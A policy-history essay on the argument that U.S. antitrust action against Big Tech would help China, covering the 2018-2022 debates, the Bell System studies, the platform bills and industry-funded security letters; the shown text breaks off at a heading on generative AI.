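# The China-race argument against antitrust enforcement on Big Tech, 2018 to 2025

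## What the argument claims, and its first statements and rebuttals, 2018 to 2020

The China-race argument holds that the United States should not use competition law to break up or restrict its largest technology companies, because doing so would let China take the lead in technology. Executives, trade groups and sympathetic policy researchers have made this argument since 2018 to defend Big Tech, which usually means Google (Alphabet), Apple, Facebook (Meta), Amazon and, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), Microsoft. Their opponents reply that domestic competition created the American lead. Much of the early dispute concerned older cases against AT&T, IBM, RCA and Xerox, in which Japan was the feared rival.

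### Antitrust law and the three premises

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main U.S. federal antitrust statute, forbids a company to monopolize a market through anticompetitive conduct, such as using its control of one market to shut rivals out of another. Being large is legal, and so is holding a monopoly won with a better product. The government can also challenge mergers that would lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) do most of the government's antitrust enforcement.

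If the government wins or the company settles, the remedy may be structural or behavioral. A structural remedy, commonly called a breakup, requires the company to sell or separate part of its business. A behavioral remedy, also called a conduct remedy, leaves the company whole but changes how it acts, for instance by making it license patents, share data or end exclusive contracts. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, count only one breakup of a monopolist under Section 2 in the past hundred years, that of AT&T's telephone monopoly, the Bell System, in 1984.

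A national champion is a large domestic firm that a government shields or favours so it can beat foreign rivals. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues that people who want to protect Big Tech from antitrust enforcement support this model, whether or not they use the name. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (Sitaraman, 2020) sets out the theory, which some link to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that a firm sheltered from competition has money to spare for research. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard objection that a monopolist gains little from an invention that replaces a product it already sells.

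The China-race argument rests on three premises, and its users do not always rely on all of them:

- The replacement premise: if the government weakens American platforms, Chinese platforms will take their users and markets.
- The scale premise: only very large firms can pay for the research, data and computing that technological leadership needs.
- The asymmetry premise: China does not restrain its own technology giants, so American restraint is one-sided.

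The conclusion is that antitrust enforcement against Big Tech harms the country more than it helps. The premises alone don't establish this, because one must still weigh the loss abroad against any benefits of competition at home. The replacement premise also depends on customers who would leave a smaller Facebook for a Chinese service rather than another American one.

### The hearing notes of April 2018

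On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before two Senate committees about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. He left his notes on the table during a break, and journalists photographed them, as Barr recounted in *Facebook's China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg's Hearing Notes*. One entry began with the question "Break Up FB?" The answer was "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) described this as a reply he had ready if a senator raised the subject.

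A senator did raise the possibility of a breakup, but Zuckerberg did not use the line. In the transcript from the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan (2018), Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, said that Congress tends either to regulate or to break up companies that grow powerful, and asked Zuckerberg for his thoughts on both. Zuckerberg answered only on regulation, saying that he did not think all of it was bad. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook had a monopoly, Zuckerberg replied that it "certainly doesn't feel like that to me". *7 of the Most Awkward Moments from Mark Zuckerberg's Testimony to Congress* (Ducharme, Gajanan and Abramson, 2018) includes that exchange.

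Zuckerberg's spoken remarks about China were milder and mostly about other subjects. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked which laws would help after Cambridge Analytica, Zuckerberg answered with an argument about privacy rules. According to the official U.S. Senate record, he said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that Americans must remain free to innovate there or "fall behind Chinese competitors". Later Sullivan suggested that nobody could have built Facebook in China, and Zuckerberg, to the senator's visible frustration, pointed out that China had some very strong internet companies. Asked next whether Facebook was too powerful, he called the Chinese companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should consider. This comes close to the replacement premise, but he did not tie it to a breakup.

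Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* noted that the argument was hard to square with Zuckerberg's record. He had spent years courting the Chinese government, which still blocked Facebook, and the company had reportedly developed censorship software in the hope of being allowed into the country. Quartz also doubted that regulating Facebook would speed up Chinese expansion.

The idea predated the notes: on 29 March, twelve days before the hearing, Fortune published a commentary by Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, and Michael Lind, a visiting professor at the University of Texas. Atkinson and Lind (2018) answered the question in their title, *Who Wins After U.S. Antitrust Regulators Attack?*, with China, but their reasons had little to do with social networks. They argued that American enforcers had repeatedly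 made leading firms give up technology which foreign rivals then used. In their only Chinese case, from 2016, the FTC had required the chipmaker NXP to sell its radio-frequency power business before it could buy another chipmaker, Freescale, and a Chinese investment company with state backing acquired the business. They wanted antitrust agencies to coordinate with the Commerce Department in cases involving advanced technology, but did not ask for an exemption for large firms.

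### Sandberg, Schmidt and an early AI version, 2019

A year later, Elizabeth Warren, then running for the Democratic presidential nomination, called for a plan that could make Facebook spin off Instagram and WhatsApp, and Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder, published an essay saying it was time to break the company up. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, responded on CNBC on 17 May 2019, about a week after Hughes's essay. Agence France-Presse (2019) quoted her as saying that Americans worried about the size of Chinese companies too, and that "those companies are not going to be broken up". This argument depends mainly on the asymmetry premise. Sandberg also argued that a breakup would not fix the problems people complained about, such as election security and data protection, an objection that does not depend on China.

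Within days Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google and Alphabet, told The Daily Telegraph that American and European "regulatory bias" was hurting Western technology companies and helping China. Senator Mark Warner, a frequent critic of the platforms, had said in April that if lawmakers were to "chop off the legs of Facebook and Google", Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent might replace them. *Why Monopolies Abroad Don't Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019), from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, collected these statements and argued that they presented a false choice. It said that if Facebook had to sell WhatsApp and Instagram, both would still be American services that people could use. The institute thought the main effect would be on Facebook's hold over advertising data.

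That reply seriously weakens the replacement premise as Warner put it, since selling a subsidiary is not the same as crippling the parent. It is less effective against the scale premise, which David S. Lee, a senior lecturer at the University of Hong Kong, had already applied to AI. In June 2019 he argued in the Nikkei Asian Review that data is the fuel of AI and that only very large companies can collect enough of it. According to Biometric Update's summary, *Antitrust action could doom U.S. in AI race, Hong Kong academic argues*, Chinese users trade privacy for convenience in "super apps", which give their owners data on a scale that smaller American firms could not match. Lee warned that historians might then see antitrust action as the reason why America "lost the war for artificial intelligence". He was writing more than three years before ChatGPT, and he treated consumer data as the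 scarce input, with little attention to computing power or capital.

### Wu's reply: IBM, AT&T and Japan

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, made the best-known early rebuttal in the New York Times essay *Don't Fall for Facebook's 'China Argument'*, published on 10 December 2018. Wu called the argument Big Tech's version of "too big to fail". He accepted that China's technology sector was growing fast with state support, and that by one count eight of the world's twenty largest technology firms were Chinese. But he objected that the United States had faced the same choice before, with Japan.

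In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Japanese company NEC was challenging IBM in mainframe computers, while Sony, Panasonic and Toshiba were taking over consumer electronics. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry backed the country's leading firms with an industrial policy that many observers thought infallible. Wu argued that, by the logic of Zuckerberg's notes, Washington should have protected IBM and AT&T. Instead, it pursued IBM through thirteen years of investigation and trial, and in 1984 it split AT&T into eight companies. Wu conceded that this weakened some of the strongest American firms at a critical moment.

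Wu argued that new companies then grew without fear that a monopolist would crush them. An independent software industry appeared, with Microsoft, Sun and Lotus. Apple and others sold personal computers, and CompuServe and America Online moved into online networking, which led to the internet economy. Japan meanwhile kept promoting NEC's mainframes, put more money into supercomputers, and never broke up its telephone monopolist NTT, which left little room for start-ups even in mobile phones, where Japan briefly led. It came late to software and personal computers and, in his judgment, never really recovered.

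The sequence of events is right, and it shows at least that a country can prosecute its technology leaders during a contest with a foreign power and still lead the next wave of technology. It is harder to establish that the prosecutions caused that wave. Two countries make a small sample, and Japan and the United States differed in much besides antitrust policy. The IBM case is the weaker of the two because the suit ended without any remedy. Melugin (2021), in *Antitrust's Greatest Misses*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, stresses that the DOJ dropped the case as "without merit" and counts higher prices for IBM's customers among the suit's results. Wu has to argue that years of scrutiny made IBM cautious, which is plausible but hard to measure because the suit was dismissed.

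### Atkinson's reply: industries lost abroad

Atkinson drew the opposite conclusion from the same century of cases. He and Lind had already written about the transistor, which AT&T invented at Bell Laboratories. In 1952, under antitrust pressure, AT&T licensed it to 35 companies for only $25,000. Texas Instruments benefited, as did Sony, then a small, struggling Japanese firm that later took market share from American electronics makers.

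His worst case was RCA, which dominated colour television. The DOJ required it to license its patents to American competitors for free but let it charge foreigners the usual royalties. RCA relied partly on licence income, so it licensed them to Japanese manufacturers, who then took over the American market while their home market was protected. Atkinson and Lind cited an estimate that RCA's monopoly had raised the price of televisions by just 2.26 percent.

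By 2021 Atkinson was arguing directly against breaking up Big Tech. Atkinson wrote in The Wall Street Journal that in 1925 the DOJ threatened to break up AT&T unless it sold the foreign factories of Western Electric, its equipment subsidiary, and that this gave rise to later foreign competitors. ITIF's *Antitrust Can Hurt U.S. Competitiveness* (2021) argued that Chinese companies were waiting for the same kind of boost. According to ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), the FTC's 1970s settlement with Xerox opened some 1,700 patents to rivals for little or nothing and made the company give Japanese competitors blueprints and technical specifications. The R Street Institute, another free-market group, used the Xerox example in 2025 to argue against the lawsuits then pending over Google, Meta and Amazon.

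These cases show that a badly designed remedy can move technology abroad. But the transistor, RCA and Xerox cases all involved patent licensing, which is a conduct remedy, while Sandberg was arguing against a breakup. RCA's decree gave the company a reason to prefer foreign licensees, an error that a court could avoid and still enforce antitrust law. The cases also have little bearing on the replacement premise, because Japanese firms won with American inventions, which is different from Facebook's users moving to Tencent.

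Telecommunications equipment is the closest thing to a test of what a breakup does. In *Who Lost Lucent?*, an August 2020 essay in American Affairs, Atkinson claimed that America would still lead the world in this industry if not for aggressive antitrust policy. The Chinese company Huawei had by then become the main worry in the industry. After the 1984 breakup of AT&T, local telephone companies no longer had to buy from Western Electric, and both Ericsson of Sweden and Nortel of Canada credited the breakup with their growth in the American market.

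Atkinson's own account makes the claim hard to sustain in that form. Lucent, which inherited Western Electric's business, was the largest equipment maker in the world in 1999, fifteen years after the breakup, with revenue of $38.3 billion. He blames several other things for its collapse after 2000: the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which drew in hundreds of new carriers that bought on credit and went bankrupt; research cuts made to please shareholders; and foreign governments that protected their own firms. He adds that AT&T could have kept Western Electric together with the local telephone companies, but chose not to because it wanted to enter the computer business. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats the causes of the decline as debated and lists antitrust pressure as one contributing factor, which seems about right.

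### What economists found in the Bell cases

Martin Watzinger, Monika Schnitzer and their co-authors have measured what happened to innovation after both of the major antitrust cases against the Bell System. In the earlier case, the government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense lobbied hard against a breakup because it considered Bell vital to national defence, and the DOJ settled in 1956 for a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell stayed whole, but it had to stay out of every industry except telecommunications and license all 7,820 of its existing patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, without royalties.

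In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) counted how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents, to measure how many inventions built on them. Citations rose by 17 percent in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent, while large and old companies increased theirs by only around 6 percent. Citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the market targeted by the lawsuit. Bell's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so free patents were of little use to a would-be competitor. In the final version, published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues used closely matched non-Bell patents as the comparison group and again found a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

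The Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement again in the early 1980s, but this time the DOJ official in charge, William Baxter, insisted on separation. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the effect of the 1984 breakup with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same years in a similar unaffected group. The affected group was 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and the comparison group was neighbouring fields in which it had received fewer. Patenting in the two groups moved in parallel until the breakup was announced in 1982. Afterwards, patents by American inventors rose 19 percent more in Bell's fields (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). That is 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents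 granted to American inventors.

The fear that a breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories was partly right. Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, than a synthetic Bell, a weighted blend of IBM, Kodak and General Electric whose earlier patenting tracked Bell's. Some of this gap may reflect IBM's greater freedom after its own antitrust suit ended, on the day AT&T agreed to the breakup, since IBM made up almost half of the blend. Yet the number of highly cited Bell patents rose, and other companies' gains far outweighed Bell's losses. Companies that already held patents accounted for 63 percent of the overall increase. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect, about 15 percent, in oil technology after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

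This is good evidence for Wu's view of AT&T, better than any he had in 2018. It also weakens the scale premise in a case where the premise looked strong, since few companies have ever had a laboratory like Bell's. It does not refute Atkinson, because a patent count measures inventions and shows little about who later builds and sells the equipment. Foreign inventors also took out more US patents in these fields after 1984, and Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. American inventiveness and foreign market share could both rise, and for a while they apparently did. The two Bell cases also suggest that the choice of remedy matters a good deal, since licensing spread Bell's technology widely but left its core market closed, while separation opened that market to Americans and foreigners.

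### Security arguments for and against a breakup

In *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (October 2019), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought that national security gave reasons both for and against antitrust enforcement. He pointed to JEDI, the Pentagon's planned global cloud, for which the Defense Department had found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft. He also pointed to intelligence. American law can compel American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, and the largest platforms are useful for this because people all over the world, including hostile ones, use them. Bateman argued that smaller companies would lose users to rivals such as Alibaba or Baidu, which can ignore American orders. This applies the replacement premise to a specific harm, the loss of intelligence, though Bateman did not estimate how many users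 would move.

Bateman also saw risks in leaving the companies alone. He blamed Facebook and YouTube for algorithms that terrorist recruiters and foreign governments had exploited, and criticized Google for opening a research centre in China and Apple for censoring apps there. He wanted enforcers to separate complaints about bigness from claims of unlawful conduct, and to leave the federal government in charge of the cases. Unlike Sandberg, he asked for any remedy to be fitted to security needs, and he warned companies against "simply waving the flag". He also wanted Congress to hear from security experts, and a group of former security officials wrote to it in 2021.

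Sitaraman went further in January 2020, arguing that the security case against a breakup was backwards because Big Tech was not competing with China on America's behalf. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing and worked on Dragonfly, a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, Amazon ran a large cloud business in China, and Apple made its phones there. Chinese policy requires private firms to share technology with the military, so he thought this work probably helped the Chinese state and that the profits gave Beijing leverage over the companies. Facebook was an exception only because China had kept it out.

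Sitaraman's argument about innovation follows Wu and Arrow. He illustrates it with AT&T, a protected firm whose inventors at Bell built recording devices in the 1930s that could have become answering machines. AT&T's managers held the devices back for fear that people would use the telephone less. Sitaraman also addressed the objection that AI, robotics and quantum computing cost too much for smaller firms. He answered that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp, and that public research money and a public pool of data could supply what smaller firms lacked. His answer depends on how likely that public funding is, since a breakup without it would be a different policy from the one he defended.

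He also warned that the Pentagon would become as dependent on a few technology companies as it already was on a few arms makers. Government auditors had found that 67 percent of 183 major weapons contracts involved no competition. Bateman had seen the same shortage of bidders as a reason not to break up the large companies.

Sitaraman himself raised the main difficulty with the entanglement argument. Companies earning monopoly profits at home might not need the Chinese market and could refuse Beijing's terms, while small firms on thin margins might all come to depend on Chinese customers. He replied that "theory is not reality," because the American market was already concentrated and its biggest companies were desperate to expand in China. This shows that monopoly profits had not kept them away, but not that smaller firms would behave better, since he had no competitive technology sector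 to compare them with. He expected only that, among many companies, enough would choose to stay out of China to leave the United States less exposed.

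## The platform bills and the national security letters, 2021 to 2022

In October 2020 a House subcommittee finished a 16-month investigation of Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple, and in June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved four bills that grew out of it. Until then the companies and their allies had mostly used the China-race argument against proposals in speeches and campaign plans. Now they began to object to particular clauses of the bills on national security grounds.

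### What the bills would have done

The five platform bills, four from the House and one from the Senate, would have set special competition rules for the largest online platforms. *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills* (Sykes, 2021), an analysis for the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, covers the House bills.

- The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) would have barred platforms from favouring their own products, as when Google ranks its own travel service above Expedia. It listed 13 kinds of forbidden conduct, including using sellers' data to develop competing products.
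- The ACCESS Act would have made platforms let users take their data elsewhere, and make their services work with those of competitors.
- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have stopped platforms from buying actual or potential competitors.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have forced them out of businesses that created a conflict of interest. Amazon, for instance, could not have run a marketplace and sold its own brands there.
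- The Open App Markets Act, from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, dealt with app stores. The Center for American Progress (2022), a left-leaning think tank, described its aim as giving consumers "competitive, functional app ecosystems".

Only the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have required a breakup, though CCIA's blog called the whole House package "breakup bills". AICOA regulated conduct, but went well beyond existing antitrust law because the government would not have had to prove monopoly power. The House version would have covered platforms that other businesses depended on, that had at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users, and whose owner had sales or a market value above $600 billion. The drafters reportedly thought only the four companies qualified.

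### The trade group's objections

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include all four companies, had the law firm King & Spalding examine the House bills. The resulting paper, *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills*, appeared on 13 September 2021. Bloomberg Law covered it the same day under the headline *Antitrust Bills Risk National Security, Tech-Funded Study Says*.

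The lawyers found a security problem in each bill. AICOA and the ACCESS Act would have opened the platforms to other businesses without excluding foreign ones, so a company under Beijing's influence might demand user data or even source code. AICOA's ban on discrimination might also keep a platform from acting against Chinese disinformation. The merger bill restrained only a few American buyers, so foreign companies could acquire promising start-ups with fewer rival bidders and at lower prices. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would put whole businesses up for sale, and foreign buyers would again benefit because the other large platforms probably could not bid.

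CCIA had a fair complaint about access. The House version of AICOA let a platform defend conduct as necessary to protect privacy or prevent a violation of law, but the platform had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. That standard is hard to meet when a company only suspects a developer. But Congress can fix such a defect by amendment, and in May 2022 Senator Amy Klobuchar, AICOA's lead sponsor in the Senate, released a draft that exempted cases of "significant cybersecurity risk" from the access rule.

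The merger objection had a precedent in the NXP sale that Atkinson and Lind complained about in 2018. The FTC had ordered NXP to sell a business, and a Chinese investor with state backing bought it. But the president can already block foreign takeovers that threaten national security, and CCIA did not explain why this power would not be enough.

CCIA's claim that the bills entirely exempted foreign rivals was weaker. The bills set thresholds based on size and American users, not nationality. In the Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022), Sykes lists TikTok among the platforms that Klobuchar's draft might cover, because that version also counted platforms with a billion users worldwide. The bills would not have covered a company with little business in America, whether it was Chinese or American.

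The paper also relied on the scale premise. CCIA quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, on the loop in which more users bring more data, more data improves algorithms, and better algorithms bring more users. The sponsors of the ACCESS Act had a similar loop in mind, but they wanted to weaken it because it also keeps new American companies out.

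### The letter of September 2021

On 15 September, two days after CCIA's paper, twelve former security officials wrote to the House leaders, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin McCarthy. The signers included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte. According to Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race*, they argued that China was building national champions and that breaking up American companies could impede the innovation needed to stay ahead. They also used the replacement premise, predicting that foreign competitors would displace American leaders "both at home and abroad".

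The former officials asked only that Congress set up a study with the administration and hold the bills until it understood the consequences. The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China* quotes their complaint that the bills required no similar oversight of Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, and so would leave them "in a better position to assume global preeminence". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the letter's real purpose was delay. Representative David Cicilline, who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, was seeking a House vote that autumn, and a study would almost certainly have pushed it back.

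Axios also reported that several signatories had joined the boards of organisations that took money from, or worked for, technology companies such as Google and Amazon. Coats, who had the closest connection, worked at King & Spalding and had helped write CCIA's paper, as Competition Policy International's *New Study Says Antitrust Bills Put US Security at Risk* noted. On the day of the letter, CCIA promoted it on its blog, Project DISCO, as a warning from prominent former officials. The paper and the letter were therefore less independent of each other than they looked.

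### Replies from Congress, the White House and advocacy groups

Cicilline, a Democrat, told Axios that these were "the same arguments that Facebook and Google have been making" to avoid regulation. He thought that weak competition had slowed innovation and that the slowdown itself endangered national security. A spokesperson for the subcommittee's senior Republican, Ken Buck, said that the four companies were the ones hurting American competition.

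In his executive order of 9 July 2021, *Promoting Competition in the American Economy*, President Biden had already rejected "the tolerance of domestic monopolization" as the answer to unfair pressure from foreign monopolies and state-backed firms. He called instead for competition among firms of every size. The order set out policy and encouraged agencies to act, but did not change antitrust law. President Trump revoked it on 13 August 2025, as Digital Policy Alert recorded.

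EFF compared the letter to AT&T's 1981 lobbying campaign, which persuaded the Defense Department that a monopoly telephone network was essential to national security. By then a federal jury had awarded MCI, a competitor, $1.8 billion in antitrust damages against AT&T. The comparison shows that a security claim can be wrong, or at least that the government can overrule one without disaster, but it doesn't show whether the letter's claim was wrong.

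The fullest reply came on 12 October from the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), an anti-monopoly group, and four other organisations. They disputed three assumptions in the officials' letter: that monopolies look after national security, foster innovation, and provide better security than open markets do.

Against the first argument, they described the companies' efforts to please Beijing, much as Sitaraman had in 2020, and added that Zuckerberg had asked Xi Jinping to name his daughter. On innovation, they blamed Facebook for killing Vine, an American video app, and leaving a gap that TikTok filled. Twitter owned Vine and closed it, so Facebook's share of the blame is disputable. On security, they argued that a few giant companies are very attractive targets for Chinese hackers. They also thought America could never match China's market size or its state's power to direct companies,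 and should compete through open markets instead.

Julie Carlson answered them in ITIF's *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy* (2022). She wrote that small companies were no more patriotic than large ones, and that firms in other industries also gave in to pressure from Beijing. In 2018 Marriott and Delta Air Lines apologised after China took down their websites over references to Taiwan and Hong Kong. Her argument is a good answer to the charge of disloyalty, but it gives no security reason to keep the platforms large.

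Carlson put more weight on research. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft spent $128 billion on research and development in 2020, more than all Japanese firms together and over a third of all Chinese spending, public and private. She also drew on an economic theory that the effect of competition varies by industry. More competition pushes evenly matched firms to innovate to get ahead, but when one firm leads, it can discourage the others from innovating because they would gain less from becoming the leader. Carlson thought that American industries might be closer to the second case.

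The spending figures illustrate the scale premise, but they don't show how much the companies' parts would spend after a breakup. Neither AICOA nor the ACCESS Act would have broken up the companies. The Bell breakup is a useful check on the premise because patenting in Bell's fields rose even though Bell's own patenting fell. Carlson said only that American industries "may" fit the theory, and she offered no evidence that the platforms' markets did.

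Carlson warned that antitrust enforcement would degrade American products and drive users to TikTok. But TikTok had won its American audience while Facebook was intact, so Facebook's size had not kept a Chinese rival out. TikTok's success does support one part of the replacement premise, that Americans will move to a Chinese platform if they like it.

### China restrains its own platforms

China's treatment of its own technology companies directly tested the asymmetry premise in these years. In 2020 Xi blocked the record stock-market listing of Ant Group, the financial company associated with Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. In December the Chinese market regulator began investigating Alibaba's shopping platform, and in April 2021 it fined the company $2.8 billion for hindering competition. Days later the government ordered Ant to restructure. In September the Financial Times reported that regulators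 wanted to break up Alipay, Ant's payments app. The twelve officials, writing that same week, did not mention any of this.

The Brookings commentary *The Chinese government embraces tech industry competition* quoted Sandberg's assurance that Chinese companies would not be broken up and said the argument had run "out of gas". It took the crackdown as evidence that even Beijing considered competition and access to data necessary for innovation.

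Defenders of the premise can reply, with considerable justification, that Beijing was asserting political control and had little interest in competition. The Carnegie Endowment's *Fear of Chinese Competition Won't Preserve U.S. Tech Leadership* (2022) lists several motives for the crackdown, including consolidating power, advancing Xi's "common prosperity" programme and solving real social problems. Even the Brookings commentary acknowledged that state control of data served Chinese surveillance. Ant's chief executive praised the government's "scientific and pragmatic spirit", a response American companies rarely give to antitrust orders.

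If control was the main motive, the crackdown is poor evidence that antitrust enforcement helps innovation. But the reply does not support Sandberg's premise, which was about whether China restrains its companies, because a fine or a forced restructuring restrains a company whatever the reason for it. A narrower version of the premise still holds, since Beijing can drop its restrictions as soon as they get in the way of its aims, while an American statute or court order may bind a company for years. Few people who made the China-race argument, however, framed it in terms of how quickly each government can change course. In June 2022, fourteen months after the Alibaba fine, Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Trump, was still telling Fox Business that China "has no antitrust laws".

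### Russia, cybersecurity and the letters of 2022

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AICOA in January 2022. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, raised national security concerns at that session, and TechNet, another technology trade group, quoted the September letter in support of her. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Antitrust Legislative Proposals* (2022) cited Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, who feared that the bill could make American companies share data with bad actors under Chinese control.

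After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, opponents of the bills shifted their emphasis to Russia. On 18 April seven former officials published an open letter, which TechNet circulated, about Russian disinformation and cyberattacks. Three of them, Panetta, Michael Morell and Frances Townsend, had also signed the September letter. The new signatories included James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, and Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary. The seven credited American platforms with showing the world the killings in Bucha and with disrupting Russian and Belarusian threats. They feared that equal access for all "business users" would let in foreign adversaries, and asked Congress to send the bills to its armed services, intelligence and homeland security committees. Johnson disclosed in a note that his law firm had technology clients with an interest in the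 legislation.

This version of the argument depends on how the access rules would work, not on any of the three premises. A platform might have to admit a hostile app even if no Chinese company ever replaced an American one and China regulated its own platforms strictly. Five weeks later, Klobuchar's draft added its cybersecurity exemption.

The exemption did not satisfy Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser. On 14 June he and twelve other former officials, most of them from the Trump administration, wrote to the Republican leaders in Congress. John Ratcliffe and Brian Cavanaugh were among the signatories. In *Maintaining America's Technology Edge Over China* (2022) they said that the revision "does not ameliorate our concerns" but did not say what was wrong with it. If the bills passed, they wrote, "China would quickly surpass and displace us in the tech sector". They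 named fields including AI, quantum computing and chipmaking, but did not explain how rules for app stores and search rankings would slow work on any of them.

The letter was plainly meant for Republicans. Its signatories accepted conservative complaints about censorship but suggested that the market was already correcting the problem, for example through Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. They also asked Congress to restrict or, if justified, ban Chinese competitors such as ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent. That proposal weakens their case against the bills, because Congress could keep Chinese platforms out of the American market and still regulate Big Tech. The argument that Chinese companies would replace American ones would then matter mainly in other countries.

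### Who paid for the campaign

Two years later the journalist Lee Fang examined CCIA's tax disclosures and reported, in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms* (2024), that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm, American Global Strategies, at least $1,012,500. O'Brien, Ratcliffe and Cavanaugh had not disclosed the payments in their letter, and CCIA had repeatedly cited O'Brien's warnings as if he were a neutral expert. Siviq's *American Global Strategies LLC*, an index of tax filings, puts CCIA's payments to the firm at $2,812,500 over three returns, the latest for 2024. The filings do not show that the other ten signatories received money.

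Meta worked less openly, through the American Edge Project, a group that Facebook founded and funded. Brookings' *History repeats itself with Big Tech's misleading advertising* describes the group's television advertisements. In one, a small business owner from Mississippi warned that new laws would make companies like hers "dependent on China for the technology we use every day". The advertisements did not name a bill or mention Meta, whose funding American Edge disclosed only deep in its website. The Consumer Technology Association, another industry group, ran an advertisement about Russian cyberwarfare. The Wall Street Journal counted $36 million in advertising against the legislation, of which CCIA spent over $24 million. Most of CCIA's advertising was about products people liked, such as Amazon's two-day delivery.

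Funding ties, especially undisclosed ones, bear on a speaker's credibility, but they do not refute the argument. Whether AICOA would have forced Apple to admit a dangerous app depends on the text of the bill, not on who is paid to make the claim. Funding is also a poor guide to what people will say. Brookings published a commentary attacking the campaign by Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and disclosed beneath it that all four were donors. The payments do undermine the letters' appeal to authority, because the letters contained little evidence beyond the signatories' experience, and readers could not judge that properly without knowing who was paying.

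### Why AICOA never reached a vote

In *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress' most aggressive oversight bill*, Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) reported in September that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021 as they fought AICOA. It is unclear how much of this was spent on AICOA alone. On 16 November, supporters were still appealing to congressional leaders in a letter published by Article 19 (2022), a free-expression organisation. They noted that neither AICOA nor the Open App Markets Act had received a floor vote in either chamber. AICOA had still not received one when that Congress ended.

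The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where it had 13 co-sponsors. Klobuchar was confident that it would pass if senators had to vote, but the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, told donors in July that it lacked the votes. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made the same point, saying that with enough votes "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". Time was also short, because government funding was due to run out at the end of September and the midterm elections were in November. McCarthy, the likely next Speaker, opposed the bills. Lobbyists knew this and tried to delay the bills until time ran out.

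Content moderation was probably a bigger obstacle among Democrats than China was. AICOA would have stopped platforms from applying their terms of service unequally to similar businesses, and several Democrats feared this would protect hate speech and misinformation. On 14 June, the same day as O'Brien's letter, Senator Brian Schatz and colleagues wrote to Klobuchar asking for a change, and Schatz and Ron Wyden promised to support the bill if they got it. Cicilline insisted that the bill did not apply to content moderation. But Ted Cruz, a Republican, backed it partly because he believed it did, so an amendment to win over Schatz and Wyden risked losing Republican votes.

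The security argument had some effect. Feinstein and Cotton raised it in committee, and Klobuchar's changes addressed part of it. It also gave wavering senators a respectable reason to wait, although nobody has shown that it decided any votes. At a later Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, one of the sponsors blamed "unprecedented" lobbying. That explanation fits the spending figures but leaves out the split among the bill's supporters. With the bills stalled, the fight over the platforms' power moved to the courts, where the DOJ had sued Google and the FTC had sued Facebook in 2020.

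## Generative AI changes the argument, 2023 to 2024

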